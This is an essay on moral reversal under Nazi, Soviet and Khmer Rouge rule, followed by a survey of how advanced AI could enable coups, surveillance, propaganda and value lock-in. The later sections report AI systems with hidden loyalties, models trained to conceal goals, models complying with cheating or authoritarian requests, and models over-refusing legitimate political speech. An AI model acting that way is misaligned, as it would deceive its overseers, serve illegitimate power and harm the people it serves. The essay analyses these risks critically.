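Foreign armies overthrew the regimes in Germany and Cambodia after resistance from within had failed. German officers tried and failed to kill Hitler in July 1944, and in 1978 Pol Pot's forces crushed the revolt they had provoked in eastern Cambodia. Defeat alone did not always stop the killing. At the Kaufbeuren-Irsee asylum in Bavaria, staff killed a four-year-old boy on 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany had surrendered and a month after American troops had reached the town. The soldiers had stayed outside because of a sign warning of typhus. The staff were no longer under orders, but they continued until outsiders came in and stopped them in early July.

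An invader may have no interest in restoring the older morality. Soviet troops ended Nazi rule in eastern Germany and helped to set up another dictatorship there, and Vietnam invaded Cambodia mainly because the Khmer Rouge kept attacking its villages. Cambodians went back to eating with their families and trading in markets because the new government was either too weak to prevent it or sensible enough not to try. Defeat can also discredit a regime for the wrong reason, as West German opinion of Hitler in 1955 shows, but it gave people time in which they could come to reject the regime for better reasons.

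The Soviet case shows that mass killing can stop without a foreign invasion. Stalin's successors had good reason to end a terror that might have reached them next. But they had helped to run it, and they decided how much of the truth to admit. Nobody held a trial like Nuremberg for the surviving organisers. The reform depended on Stalin's death and his successors' fear of each other, so Soviet citizens could hardly have counted on it.

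It also mattered whether people remembered life before the regime. The Nazis and the Khmer Rouge fell while most adults could still remember living by other rules. West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him. By contrast, a Russian who was 20 at the revolution would have been 94 when the Soviet Union ended in 1991, and most Russians had never learned the religious habits of their grandparents. In surveys compiled by the Pew Research Center, the share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox rose from 31 to 72 per cent between 1991 and 2008, but the share who went to church at least once a month rose only from 2 to 7 per cent.

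## Whether the cases show that moral attitudes are fragile

Writers often cite Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Khmer Rouge as evidence that ordinary morality gives way easily. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Before the takeover, most people accepted a norm, such as the rule against robbing or killing peaceful neighbours.
2. A small group then gained control of the state and removed the checks on its power.
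3. Within a few years, the norm no longer governed how people treated the groups the new rulers had singled out.
4. So wide acceptance does not protect a norm once a few people hold that much power.

The conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that the takeover caused the change. The conclusion is also limited to the claim that acceptance failed to protect a norm, and people can go on accepting a norm that protects nobody. A Berliner could have disapproved of the pogrom of November 1938 as strongly as he would have in 1928, but his disapproval would not have stopped the burning of synagogues.

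### Arendt's two reversals

Hannah Arendt lectured on this problem in New York and Chicago in 1965 and 1966, and her editor later published the lectures as "Some Questions of Moral Philosophy". She took seriously the fact that the word "morality" comes from the Latin *mores*, meaning customs. According to *Moral Perplexities* (2012), a commentary on the lectures, she said that people had exchanged one set of values for another with "hardly more trouble" than it takes to change a nation's table manners. She was referring to both Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia.

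After the defeat of 1945, Germans went back to the old morality about as easily as they had abandoned it. Arendt thought this made matters worse, because people who could return to condemning murder so suddenly had probably never held either code very firmly. She counted the return as a second collapse rather than a recovery. Williams (2007), in *Ethics and human relationality*, notes that Arendt found as much conformism after totalitarianism as under it.

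Arendt was less interested in convinced Nazis than in people who went along with them. In a February 1965 lecture, quoted on the website WIST, she said that the true moral issue lay with those who "coordinated" themselves without conviction. She had watched friends do it. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture republished in 2023, she recalls public figures who changed their opinions overnight in 1933 and dropped lifelong friends, less from fear than because Nazi success had impressed them. She calls this change honest, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of conviction. Perhaps she meant that they believed what they said but would have believed the opposite just as readily if the other side had won.

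The comparison with table manners goes too far, though. Arendt was describing writers, academics and officials, whose careers depended on having acceptable opinions, and most Germans were not in that position. T4 also issued false death certificates, which would have been pointless if the patients' families had already exchanged one morality for another. The post-war surveys suggest that most Germans had kept the rule against murder throughout and that many had never fully accepted Jews as equals, which doesn't fit a complete exchange either.

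Arendt also thought that respectable people with firm standards were the first to give in, because they were used to following rules and could follow new ones. She considered doubters more reliable because they were used to making up their own minds. Walsh (2015), in *Beyond Bluebeard*, describes the few people Arendt admired, who never doubted that a crime was still a crime after the government had legalised it. But Lothar Kreyssig, the judge who refused to accept Hitler's authorisation of the T4 killings, and Bernhard Lichtenberg, the priest who prayed aloud for the Jews, were both devout Christians with very firm standards. Resistance may have depended on whether people took their standards from those around them or from somewhere else.

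### How far people had accepted the old norms

Critics of the fragility argument can reply that the norms were weak to begin with, and for some victims they plainly were. Prejudice against Jews was respectable in Germany long before 1933, the Russian Empire never gave its subjects equal rights, and Cambodian soldiers had massacred Vietnamese civilians in 1970.

Even the rule against killing patients had less support than it seemed to. In 1920 Ewald Meltzer, who ran an asylum in Saxony and opposed such killing, asked the parents of 200 disabled children whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life if experts had found the child incurable. Of the 162 who replied, 119 said yes. Some added that they would prefer not to know about it. Answering a hypothetical question is very different from handing over a child, and many families protested once the killing began, but their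 protests don't show that all of them had considered it unthinkable beforehand.

The objection is weaker for the kulaks and for Cambodia's townspeople. A schoolteacher in Phnom Penh in 1974 belonged to the majority by language, religion and ancestry, and Cambodians traditionally respected teachers. Villagers may have resented the towns, but they had no long tradition of treating townspeople as outsiders whom it was acceptable to starve. A year later, the teacher was a "new person" whose death officials described as no loss. Russian peasants had likewise seen better-off families as neighbours, if sometimes as hard bargainers, until the party labelled those families enemies.

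The weakness of some of the old norms is also little comfort, because nearly every society has a group whose standing is in dispute, and a new regime can begin with that group.

### When conduct changes more than belief

Most of the evidence from Germany, including the wide disapproval of the 1938 pogrom, suggests that behaviour changed more than private opinion. Arendt herself thought that very few people wholeheartedly agreed with the regime's late crimes, though a great many were willing to commit them. This is a good reason not to infer from the killings that Germans had come to think murder was right.

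Even if people kept their moral beliefs in private while acting against them, this does not show that wide acceptance protects a norm. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer imagines a society in which everyone comes to agree that slavery is abhorrent but nothing changes for the slaves. He says we would not call this moral progress. By the same reasoning, a Jewish family on a deportation train gained nothing from the private disapproval of the people who watched the train leave. The gap between belief and conduct also increases the danger in one respect, because a regime that can get people to cooperate without persuading them doesn't have to wait for them to change their minds.

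Private belief matters more once the regime has fallen. West German courts could try camp guards for murder under a law that jurors already understood and mostly accepted. If the Nazis had convinced the population that killing Jews was right, the courts would have had to re-educate the public first.

### War and economic collapse

Another explanation is that hardship caused the moral regression and concentrated power merely accompanied it. All three regimes followed disasters. Arendt's history of totalitarianism supports this view for Germany. According to *Mysteries of times of crisis* (2018), she argued that defeat in the First World War and the economic crisis that followed broke up the country's social classes. People lost their class identity and became isolated, and the Nazi movement gave them somewhere to belong.

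In *Testing Moral Progress*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues more generally that wealth explains changing moral views better than the gradual discovery of moral truth does. He points out that richer nations tend to hold more liberal values, that values shift as countries grow richer, and that an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual shift in values. His explanation implies that countries that become poor would lose some of their liberal values.

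The order of events in Germany counts against this as a full explanation. Unemployment fell from some six million in early 1932 to fewer than half a million in 1938, yet the exclusion of Jews became more severe over the same period. An imagined threat can provoke hostility just as a real one can. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, a summary of his book *Our Moral Fate*, adds that agitators know which signs of danger to use. The Nazis could keep up the fear of a Jewish threat after the economy had recovered because they controlled the newspapers and the radio.

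Hardship also tends to have a different result without a dictatorship. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but elections and independent courts survived. In 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. The Supreme Court upheld the removals in December 1944, but on the same day ruled that the government could not keep holding citizens it accepted were loyal. Fear had led a democracy to strip a minority of basic rights within months. But the government did not go on to murder the prisoners, and the courts and the press could still argue about its actions.

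In the Soviet Union, Stalin's government caused much of the hardship itself, so poverty cannot be treated as a separate cause of what happened in 1933. Cambodia fits the objection best. Its people had just lived through five years of civil war and bombing, and many Khmer Rouge soldiers had grown up knowing little else. Nobody can say whether the movement could have taken power in a peaceful country, or how far it would have gone there. War and economic collapse probably help such groups to gain power and make their accusations easier to believe. But the groups needed control of the police, the food supply or the army to turn those accusations into years of organised killing.

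### Dictatorships without a comparable reversal

The three regimes are famous because they were extreme, so they are a poor sample of what happens when a few people seize power. The cases show that mass moral reversal usually involves concentrated power. To judge how dangerous concentrated power is, one needs the opposite figure, which is how often it leads to such a reversal:

P(reversal | concentrated power) = number of dictatorships with a reversal ÷ number of all dictatorships

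The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz counted 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. If as many as ten of them had reversed ordinary morality as completely as the Khmer Rouge did, they would make up less than 4 per cent of the total. Ten is only an illustration, since there is no agreed measure of moral reversal, but the true share is clearly small.

Arendt distinguished totalitarian government from ordinary dictatorship on similar grounds. Ordinary dictators persecute their open opponents, often ruthlessly, but may leave private life alone, and people can still recognise their crimes as exceptions. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Totalitarianism in the Bathtub* (2024) describes fascism in Spain and Italy as violent but short of a total attack on politics. Italy and Portugal are better comparisons than Spain, where Francisco Franco's side executed around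 100,000 people or more during and after the civil war.

Benito Mussolini became Italy's prime minister in October 1922. Fascists murdered the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti in June 1924, and the outcry nearly brought Mussolini down. In January 1925 he took responsibility for everything that had happened and began building a dictatorship. His special court for political crimes sent thousands of people to prison but sentenced only 42 to death in sixteen years, of whom 31 were executed. In 1938 the government expelled Jews from schools and public employment and banned them from marrying other Italians. The deportation of Jews from Italy to the killing centres began only after German troops occupied the country in September 1943. Before then, Italian officers abroad had often refused to hand Jews over.

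Italy's record in Africa was far worse. In the early 1930s its army forced around 100,000 people in eastern Libya into camps, where tens of thousands died. It also used poison gas in Ethiopia. The Italian public had never regarded Libyans as fellow citizens, so this brutality followed existing norms more than it reversed them.

António de Oliveira Salazar governed Portugal from 1932 to 1968, and his regime lasted until 1974. It censored the press, allowed one legal party and ran a secret police force that tortured prisoners. More than thirty political prisoners died at its camp in Cape Verde. But Portugal had abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes in 1867, and Salazar never brought it back. Like Mussolini, he treated Africans much worse than he treated his own people, and forced labour continued in the colonies into the 1960s.

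Neither Mussolini nor Salazar controlled every institution. Italy's army swore loyalty to the king, who signed the racial laws but dismissed Mussolini and had him arrested in July 1943. The Catholic Church kept its own organisations in both Italy and Portugal. Salazar distrusted mass movements. He wanted obedient, devout and largely unpolitical citizens, and had no plan to create a new kind of human being.

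The Soviet Union after Stalin is a useful third comparison because so much stayed the same. In 1954 the same party ruled the same people through many of the same officials, and neither elections nor courts were free. Arendt suggested that the country probably changed from a totalitarian system to a one-party dictatorship when Stalin's successors got rid of Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in June 1953. Troops still shot dead more than twenty people during a strike in Novocherkassk in 1962, and the authorities buried the bodies secretly, but killing on the scale of 1937 never returned.

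These comparisons show that concentrated power does not reliably produce a moral reversal. The outcome depends heavily on the rulers' aims and on any institutions they do not control. But the comparisons give little reason to hope that popular morality will protect people. Soviet citizens were safer in 1954 than in 1952 because the new leaders feared another Stalin, not because the population had become much more decent.

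### Sauer on moral progress and decline

Philosophers who study moral progress disagree about what such cases mean for the future. Buchanan and Powell think that concern for outsiders spreads where people feel secure and shrinks when they feel threatened. In *Butchering Benevolence*, Sauer (2019) objects that this concedes too much to "evolutionary conservatives", who believe that human nature tightly limits how widely people can extend their concern. Societies with violent conflict and persecution need inclusive attitudes most. But if such attitudes develop only in peace and prosperity, these societies would have to solve their problems before they could develop the attitudes that were supposed to solve them.

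Arendt hoped that the habit of considering how things look to other people would guide moral judgement. *Mysteries of times of crisis* quotes the philosopher Seyla Benhabib's objection that this habit seems to disappear during the upheavals in which people most need it.

Sauer allows that progress is possible, but he thinks philosophers should rely less on individuals' feelings and more on institutions that work regardless of them. A well-designed court, for instance, can protect an unpopular defendant even if the judge dislikes him. Sauer also suggests weakening people's disgust towards a despised group, which may be easier than making them care about the group.

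The three regimes show a weakness in relying on institutions. German courts and ministries were built to work whatever their staff privately thought, which made them just as useful to the Nazis. Sauer's proposal therefore needs the further condition that no single group can capture all the institutions at once. The Nazis had captured the medical associations but not the Catholic dioceses that gathered news of the T4 killings. Buchanan could reply that security is not simply a matter of luck, since he argues that people who understand which conditions encourage hostility to outsiders could deliberately create better ones.

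In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer defends the more hopeful claim that social change is biased towards moral improvement. He expects episodes of decline but thinks the case for general decline is weak. Much of it, he says, rests on evidence that progress has slowed rather than reversed. He also thinks people overlook gradual improvements because disasters are sudden and easy to remember. Everyone noticed the 3,000 deaths of 11 September 2001, for example, but people need statistics to see that far more have escaped extreme poverty. The pessimists he answers complain mostly about pointless jobs, low birth rates and political polarisation, so refuting them does not settle how much weight to give to mass murder.

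Sauer can consistently hold both views, because one is about what protects people in the worst conditions and the other is about the direction of change over centuries. A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose that in any decade a free society has a probability *p* of falling under a regime like these three, and that a society under such a regime has a probability *r* of escaping. Over a very long time, the share of decades it spends under such regimes approaches

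*p* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

If *p* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.5, the share is about 4 per cent, which leaves plenty of time for improvement between such regimes. If *r* is also 0.02, the share is one half. If *r* is zero, the society never escapes its first such regime, however small *p* is. An optimist about the long run can therefore accept that popular morality offers little protection during a takeover, but has to assume that societies usually recover.

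### Overridden, replaced or lost

"Fragile" can mean at least three things, and some have much stronger evidence than others. The best-supported meaning is that a regime can override widely held moral attitudes, making people act against them or stand by while others do. This happened within a few years in all three countries, and the victims included both people who had been outsiders for centuries and ordinary neighbours.

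The evidence that a regime can replace moral attitudes in the young is weaker. Half a century after the war, Germans born in the 1930s were still more likely than other Germans to be committed anti-Semites, but the great majority were not. Nazi teaching also seems to have worked partly by reinforcing what some parents already believed, and the regime fell before the children it taught were old enough to teach others.

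No evidence from these countries shows that a moral attitude can be permanently lost. The rule against murder survived in all three, and Cambodians went back to family meals and Buddhist worship as soon as they could. But three recoveries prove very little, because even if every such regime had an even chance of permanently destroying a moral attitude, all three countries would still recover one time in eight. The sample is also biased, because researchers can find out what people believe after such a regime only where it has fallen or loosened its control.

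North Korea may be the most important missing case. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948, so almost nobody there can remember life under another government. More than 30,000 North Koreans have reached the South, and researchers have interviewed many of them, but people who risk their lives to leave are unlikely to be typical of those who stay. Until people in North Korea can speak freely, nobody will know which of their grandparents' moral attitudes they still hold.

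## How advanced AI could change each mechanism

Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot needed soldiers, clerks and informers to rule, as the Kim family does in North Korea today. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do this work would change how a regime imposes new rules on a population, and perhaps how long the regime lasts. No government yet runs on such systems. The evidence so far is arguments about future AI and tests of present models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

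### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger most fully in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, seizes power by using advanced AI in place of the human helpers a coup would otherwise need. The paper covers systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can also control robots.

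A leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems built to obey him alone. Davidson and colleagues imagine officials buying robot soldiers in a hurry as tension with a rival country grows. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might have its systems secretly make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until armed forces were using systems loyal to him. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal and act on it later, although in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to detect. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack an army's robots, develop weapons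 in secret or plan a conventional political takeover. Outside auditors would then have weaker tools and could miss a hidden loyalty.

The obedient workforce matters most for moral regression, because past regimes depended on large numbers of helpers who could have refused. Individual refusals seldom stopped a killing once a regime was established, as at Józefów, but the possibility of refusal can deter a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. A general who doubts that his battalions would follow him may never give the order, but he would not have that doubt about robots that obeyed only him. He also wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

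After a takeover, a ruler with an obedient AI workforce could do without the people whose cooperation earlier dictators had to buy or compel. Strikes would be much less effective, and he could replace even the allies who helped him take power. The workforce would also let him change how the state treats people without changing anyone's moral attitudes, whereas hidden loyalties and exclusive access mostly affect who can seize power.

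### Enforcement

Replacing people weakens this check only if AI systems refuse bad orders less often than people do. The most direct comparison is in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), where players reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for someone else to report the rolls on their behalf, then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to language models.

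People and models both nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of people complied, compared with 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The people who refused gave up a bonus. Köbis and colleagues suggest that they had moral qualms about cheating that a machine does not have.

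The study also found that about 95 per cent of participants reported their own die rolls honestly, but only about 15 per cent were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. A minister could likewise give an AI system a target for hospital costs without writing down what should happen to the patients.

Newer AI models differ greatly in how readily they follow a policy that requires unlawful acts. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) asked 18 models and a group of human-resources professionals to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under American employment law. When the professionals had only a job title and a list of duties, 1.2 per cent of their choices were unlawful. This rose to 11.6 per cent when a company policy required interviewers to ask about protected matters,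 though only 36 professionals took this version of the test, so the figure is rough. Under the same policy, nine models chose a larger share of unlawful questions than the professionals did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 63.4 per cent, while several models stayed close to zero. Formal policies also produced more violations than personal requests from managers, which recalls how readily German officials under the Nazis applied measures that came in legal form.

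Developers can evidently make AI systems stricter than many people. In *Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, Aka, Kwon and Kolt (2026) tested models on tasks, such as editing documents or trading shares, that became unlawful only because of an investigation or a bankruptcy. The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones.

Copies of a single model also tend to behave alike. In the experiment reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), none of the 180 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 cheated, and all 180 running on GPT-5.6 Sol did. Other models were more easily influenced by their colleagues. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 45 per cent of agents cheated alongside an honest colleague and 98 per cent alongside a dishonest one. Some men in Major Trapp's battalion volunteered to shoot and others slipped away, but an army of identical agents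 might not vary in this way. Whoever trained the model would decide, more or less once, whether nearly all of the agents would refuse or nearly all would obey.

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) put 11 openly available models through a version of Milgram's test. Most reached the strongest shock, or came close, before refusing. A post about the study, *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, suggests that a model may continue a pattern of action simply because its earlier actions are in its context, even after the stakes have risen. This resembles the small steps by which some people became perpetrators. But Milgram's experiment is famous enough to appear in the models' training data, and nobody received a real shock, so the study is weak evidence about what a model would do with a weapon.

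An AI system that always follows rules could also help a bad regime by refusing to help people evade the regime's rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refused 75.4 per cent of requests for help getting round unjust or illegitimate rules. A kulak's daughter who needed to hide her origins would have got little help from such a system.

### Surveillance

The Gestapo had few officers and relied on denunciations. Suppose a state recorded ten minutes of conversation a day from each of 60 million people. Listening to it all would take ten million hours a day, or 1.25 million people working eight-hour shifts. AI systems could do this without informers. Davidson and colleagues add that governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use for lack of staff, so cheap AI labour could lead to far more surveillance, or more prosecutions of opponents, without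 new laws.

In Granovetter's example, arresting one resident prevents a protest by a hundred, but the police have to know which one. An AI system that had analysed everyone's messages for years might identify that person before they acted. People might stop speaking frankly even at home, in front of their children.

Some existing models would help build such a system. In March 2026, political scientist Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 authoritarian scenarios, many involving surveillance or repression. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. DeepSeek, for instance, designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that penalised citizens for joining unauthorised protests.

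However, all five models almost always complied when asked to do routine programming on a system whose code made its authoritarian purpose plain. T4 depended on the same kind of routine help from clerks who booked buses. Hall also warns that his tests cannot show what an official or executive with special access to a model could get it to do.

### Schooling

Totalitarian regimes had to indoctrinate children through teachers who remembered other moral rules. Some of those teachers made little effort, as in Poland in the 1980s. An AI tutor could repeat the official view to every child for years and tailor its answers to each child's doubts. With such tutors, a regime might not have to wait a generation for teachers who grew up with its morality.

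Nobody has tested an authoritarian AI tutor on children. The closest evidence is *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), which found that 15 of 17 models promoted more authoritarian views after being given a simple authoritarian instruction. A ministry could therefore obtain such a tutor easily, but its pupils might not believe it. Twelve years of Nazi rule turned only a small minority of German children into lasting, committed anti-Semites, and bored pupils can ignore an AI tutor as easily as they ignore a teacher.

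### Propaganda and information

Nazi radio broadcast the same message everywhere, which won the party some votes but seems to have backfired in tolerant towns. AI could write a different message for each listener, talking about jobs to people in a tolerant town and about Jews to people in an antisemitic one. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) drew on more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states and found that most of the 17 models tested would help with such operations at least some of the time.

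Developers can reduce this risk. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for extreme causes, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. These studies measure whether models will write such arguments, not whether the arguments would change readers' minds.

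Concealment may be the greater danger, because someone who gets most of their information from an AI assistant may not notice what it leaves out. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions much more often than models from elsewhere.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed in one detail at a time. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more often than the same requests about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government, as one would expect if the aim were to prevent coordination, which Granovetter's model suggests is the real danger to a dictator. Liu and colleagues cannot tell how much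 of the pattern is due to regulation, because the models also differ in their training data. They also found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

Models developed elsewhere can have a similar effect. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at the social media company Meta, asked models for flyers and poems criticising various governments. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about repressive countries and 14 per cent of those about permissive ones. People whose governments punish criticism would therefore get the least help expressing it.

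Accurate information could also strengthen a ruler. Cambodia's leaders took too much rice partly because frightened officials had exaggerated the harvests. AI systems that reported the true figures might have saved many lives but also helped the Khmer Rouge stay in power.

### Lock-in

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether a regime could make its values last for millions of years. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They count values as locked in once it is very unlikely that any powerful group will ever adopt different ones.

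They argue that this would be technically possible. An AI system could learn a ruler's views in enough detail to judge new cases long after his death, and its owners could keep exact copies in many places. Other AI systems would do the regime's work in place of people with aims of their own. If those systems began to change, the regime could restart one of the stored copies, explain the situation and ask whether it approved. A regime that already dominated the world could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from arising.

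Such a regime would be safe from what ended or moderated the historical ones. Foreign armies defeated Hitler and Pol Pot, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. The worst of Soviet terror ended when Stalin died, but an AI system need not die. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible because most dictators lose power to rivals before they die of old age, whereas Stalin had made himself almost impossible to remove.

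In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to train AI to closely imitate his mind in the 1950s, then filled the party leadership, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill also expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps eventually those of their children. A regime could then design subjects who sincerely support it. Cambodians returned to Buddhism and family meals after 1979 because they remembered and still valued them, but people designed to love the regime would have no earlier values to return to.

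The ruler could start without all this technology. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 years to secure another 40. After ten rounds it would have ruled for 10,230 years. But if each round had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be about 35 per cent. Permanent lock-in is therefore possible only if the risk of failure keeps shrinking from one round to the next.

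### Objections to lock-in and to the coup scenario

Robin Hanson has long doubted that a mind can stay both unchanged and useful. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argued that large software systems become harder to adapt as people modify them, and that minds similarly become less flexible with experience. If he is right, a regime that kept its original AI judges unchanged would find them less and less suited to a changing world, while one that let them learn would risk changing their values. Hanson also expects competition to favour whichever values help their holders gain resources, even if people try to preserve other values.

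Finnveden and colleagues reply that a regime could keep resetting its AI systems, and could halt technological progress so that few new situations arose. They also think competition would matter little if one group already had overwhelming force. These replies are persuasive for a world government but less so for one dictatorship among many, because a country that stopped learning would fall behind its neighbours. Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely, and they admit they cannot rule out every way an AI system's values might drift.

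A dictator would also need AI that reliably did what he wanted, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. But if he used unreliable systems anyway and lost power, the systems themselves would probably rule instead, which would do nothing to restore the older morality.

The coup scenario can involve three failures: one group gets far ahead of its competitors, armed forces hand weapons to machines, and inspectors miss the danger. Davidson and colleagues argue that these failures are connected, which makes the combination less unlikely than it may seem. For example, a company far ahead of its competitors might be the only one able to supply or inspect military AI. Not every route needs all three failures, since a company with automated factories could build its own weapons. Davidson and colleagues call the risk alarmingly high, but no such coup has happened, so any probability would be little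 more than a guess.

Even a successful coup might not lead to moral regression, since most dictators have never attempted anything like the Khmer Rouge's programme. But those dictators had to live with armies, churches and officials they did not fully control. Mussolini might have gone further if the Italian king had been unable to dismiss him. MacAskill also thinks that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. However, advanced AI could also protect good values, for example if a society used it to entrench basic rights while leaving everything else open to democratic change.

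### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to seize power, and that governments not use AI to serve the ruling party. They suggest an emergency switch that works separately from the AI and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens.

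Some developers have adopted such rules. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic notes that past seizures of power needed many people's cooperation. It tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate ones, even for Anthropic itself, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Its criteria for legitimacy are whether the process is fair, the power stays accountable and the action is open. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should not erode participation in civic life.

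Models follow such principles unevenly. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests for help in gaining power at someone else's expense. The models refused 23.6 per cent of all requests and 41.3 per cent of those in which a whole society would lose power, so even in those cases they helped more often than not. Many of the requests were fairly ordinary and none specified an illegal method, so a model that refused them all would be useless.

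Requiring AI systems to obey the law would not stop them from carrying out persecution that the law allows. Hitler's cabinet could make laws without parliament after March 1933, so an AI system that checked only whether an order was legal would have dismissed Jewish civil servants when told to. According to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), American courts presume that military orders are lawful, and human soldiers may refuse only those that clearly violate basic protections of human dignity. An AI system that also judged whether an order was legitimate would have more freedom to refuse than a soldier does.

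Governments may not accept this. Early in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall recounts that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Hegseth's objection is partly fair, because nobody elected Amodei. If a government used several suppliers, no one company could gain such a veto, and a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would be less dangerous. But a ruler could then choose the most obedient model. Rules in individual models therefore need to be backed by limits on the government, enforced by courts and a legislature that it does not control.

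A determined leader could try to remove these safeguards before seizing power. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Safeguards can prevent that chance from arising. They also give other powerful people something specific to defend, and an attempt to remove the safeguards could serve as a warning.

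### Changing attitudes or preventing takeovers

Someone who wants a moral attitude to last, such as the belief that minorities deserve equal protection, could spend money on persuading more people to hold it or on making takeovers less likely. Let *p* be the chance of a takeover by some future date, *a* the chance that the attitude survives to that date without one, and *b* the chance that it survives if there is one. Its expected chance of survival is

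(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

The numbers below are invented, and *a* is 0.8 in both cases. The second case assumes that AI has made takeovers more likely and attitudes less likely to survive them.

| | Lower-risk case | Higher-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a takeover, *p* | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Survival after a takeover, *b* | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected survival | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Gain from raising *a* by 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
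| Gain from lowering *p* by 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Gain from removing all takeover risk | 0.02 | 0.18 |

If raising *a* by 0.05 through persuasion cost the same as lowering *p* by 0.05 through prevention, persuasion would be 4.5 times as effective as prevention in the lower-risk case but only slightly more effective in the higher-risk one. If prevention cost half as much as persuasion, it would be the better choice, but only in the higher-risk case. The decision therefore depends heavily on costs that nobody knows, as well as on *p* and *b*.

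The formula leaves out some advantages of prevention. Preventing a takeover protects many attitudes at once, while a campaign usually promotes only one. The formula also stops at a fixed date, so it does not distinguish an attitude that would recover ten years later from one that lock-in had removed forever. However, a persuasion campaign might also raise *b* if people came to hold the attitude firmly enough to keep it under a dictatorship.

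Persuasion can also lower *p*, because soldiers and officials who believe in equal protection are less likely to help someone who plans to abolish it. That effect would weaken as AI replaced these soldiers and officials, and the outcome would depend more on the attitudes of the few people who trained and commanded the AI systems.
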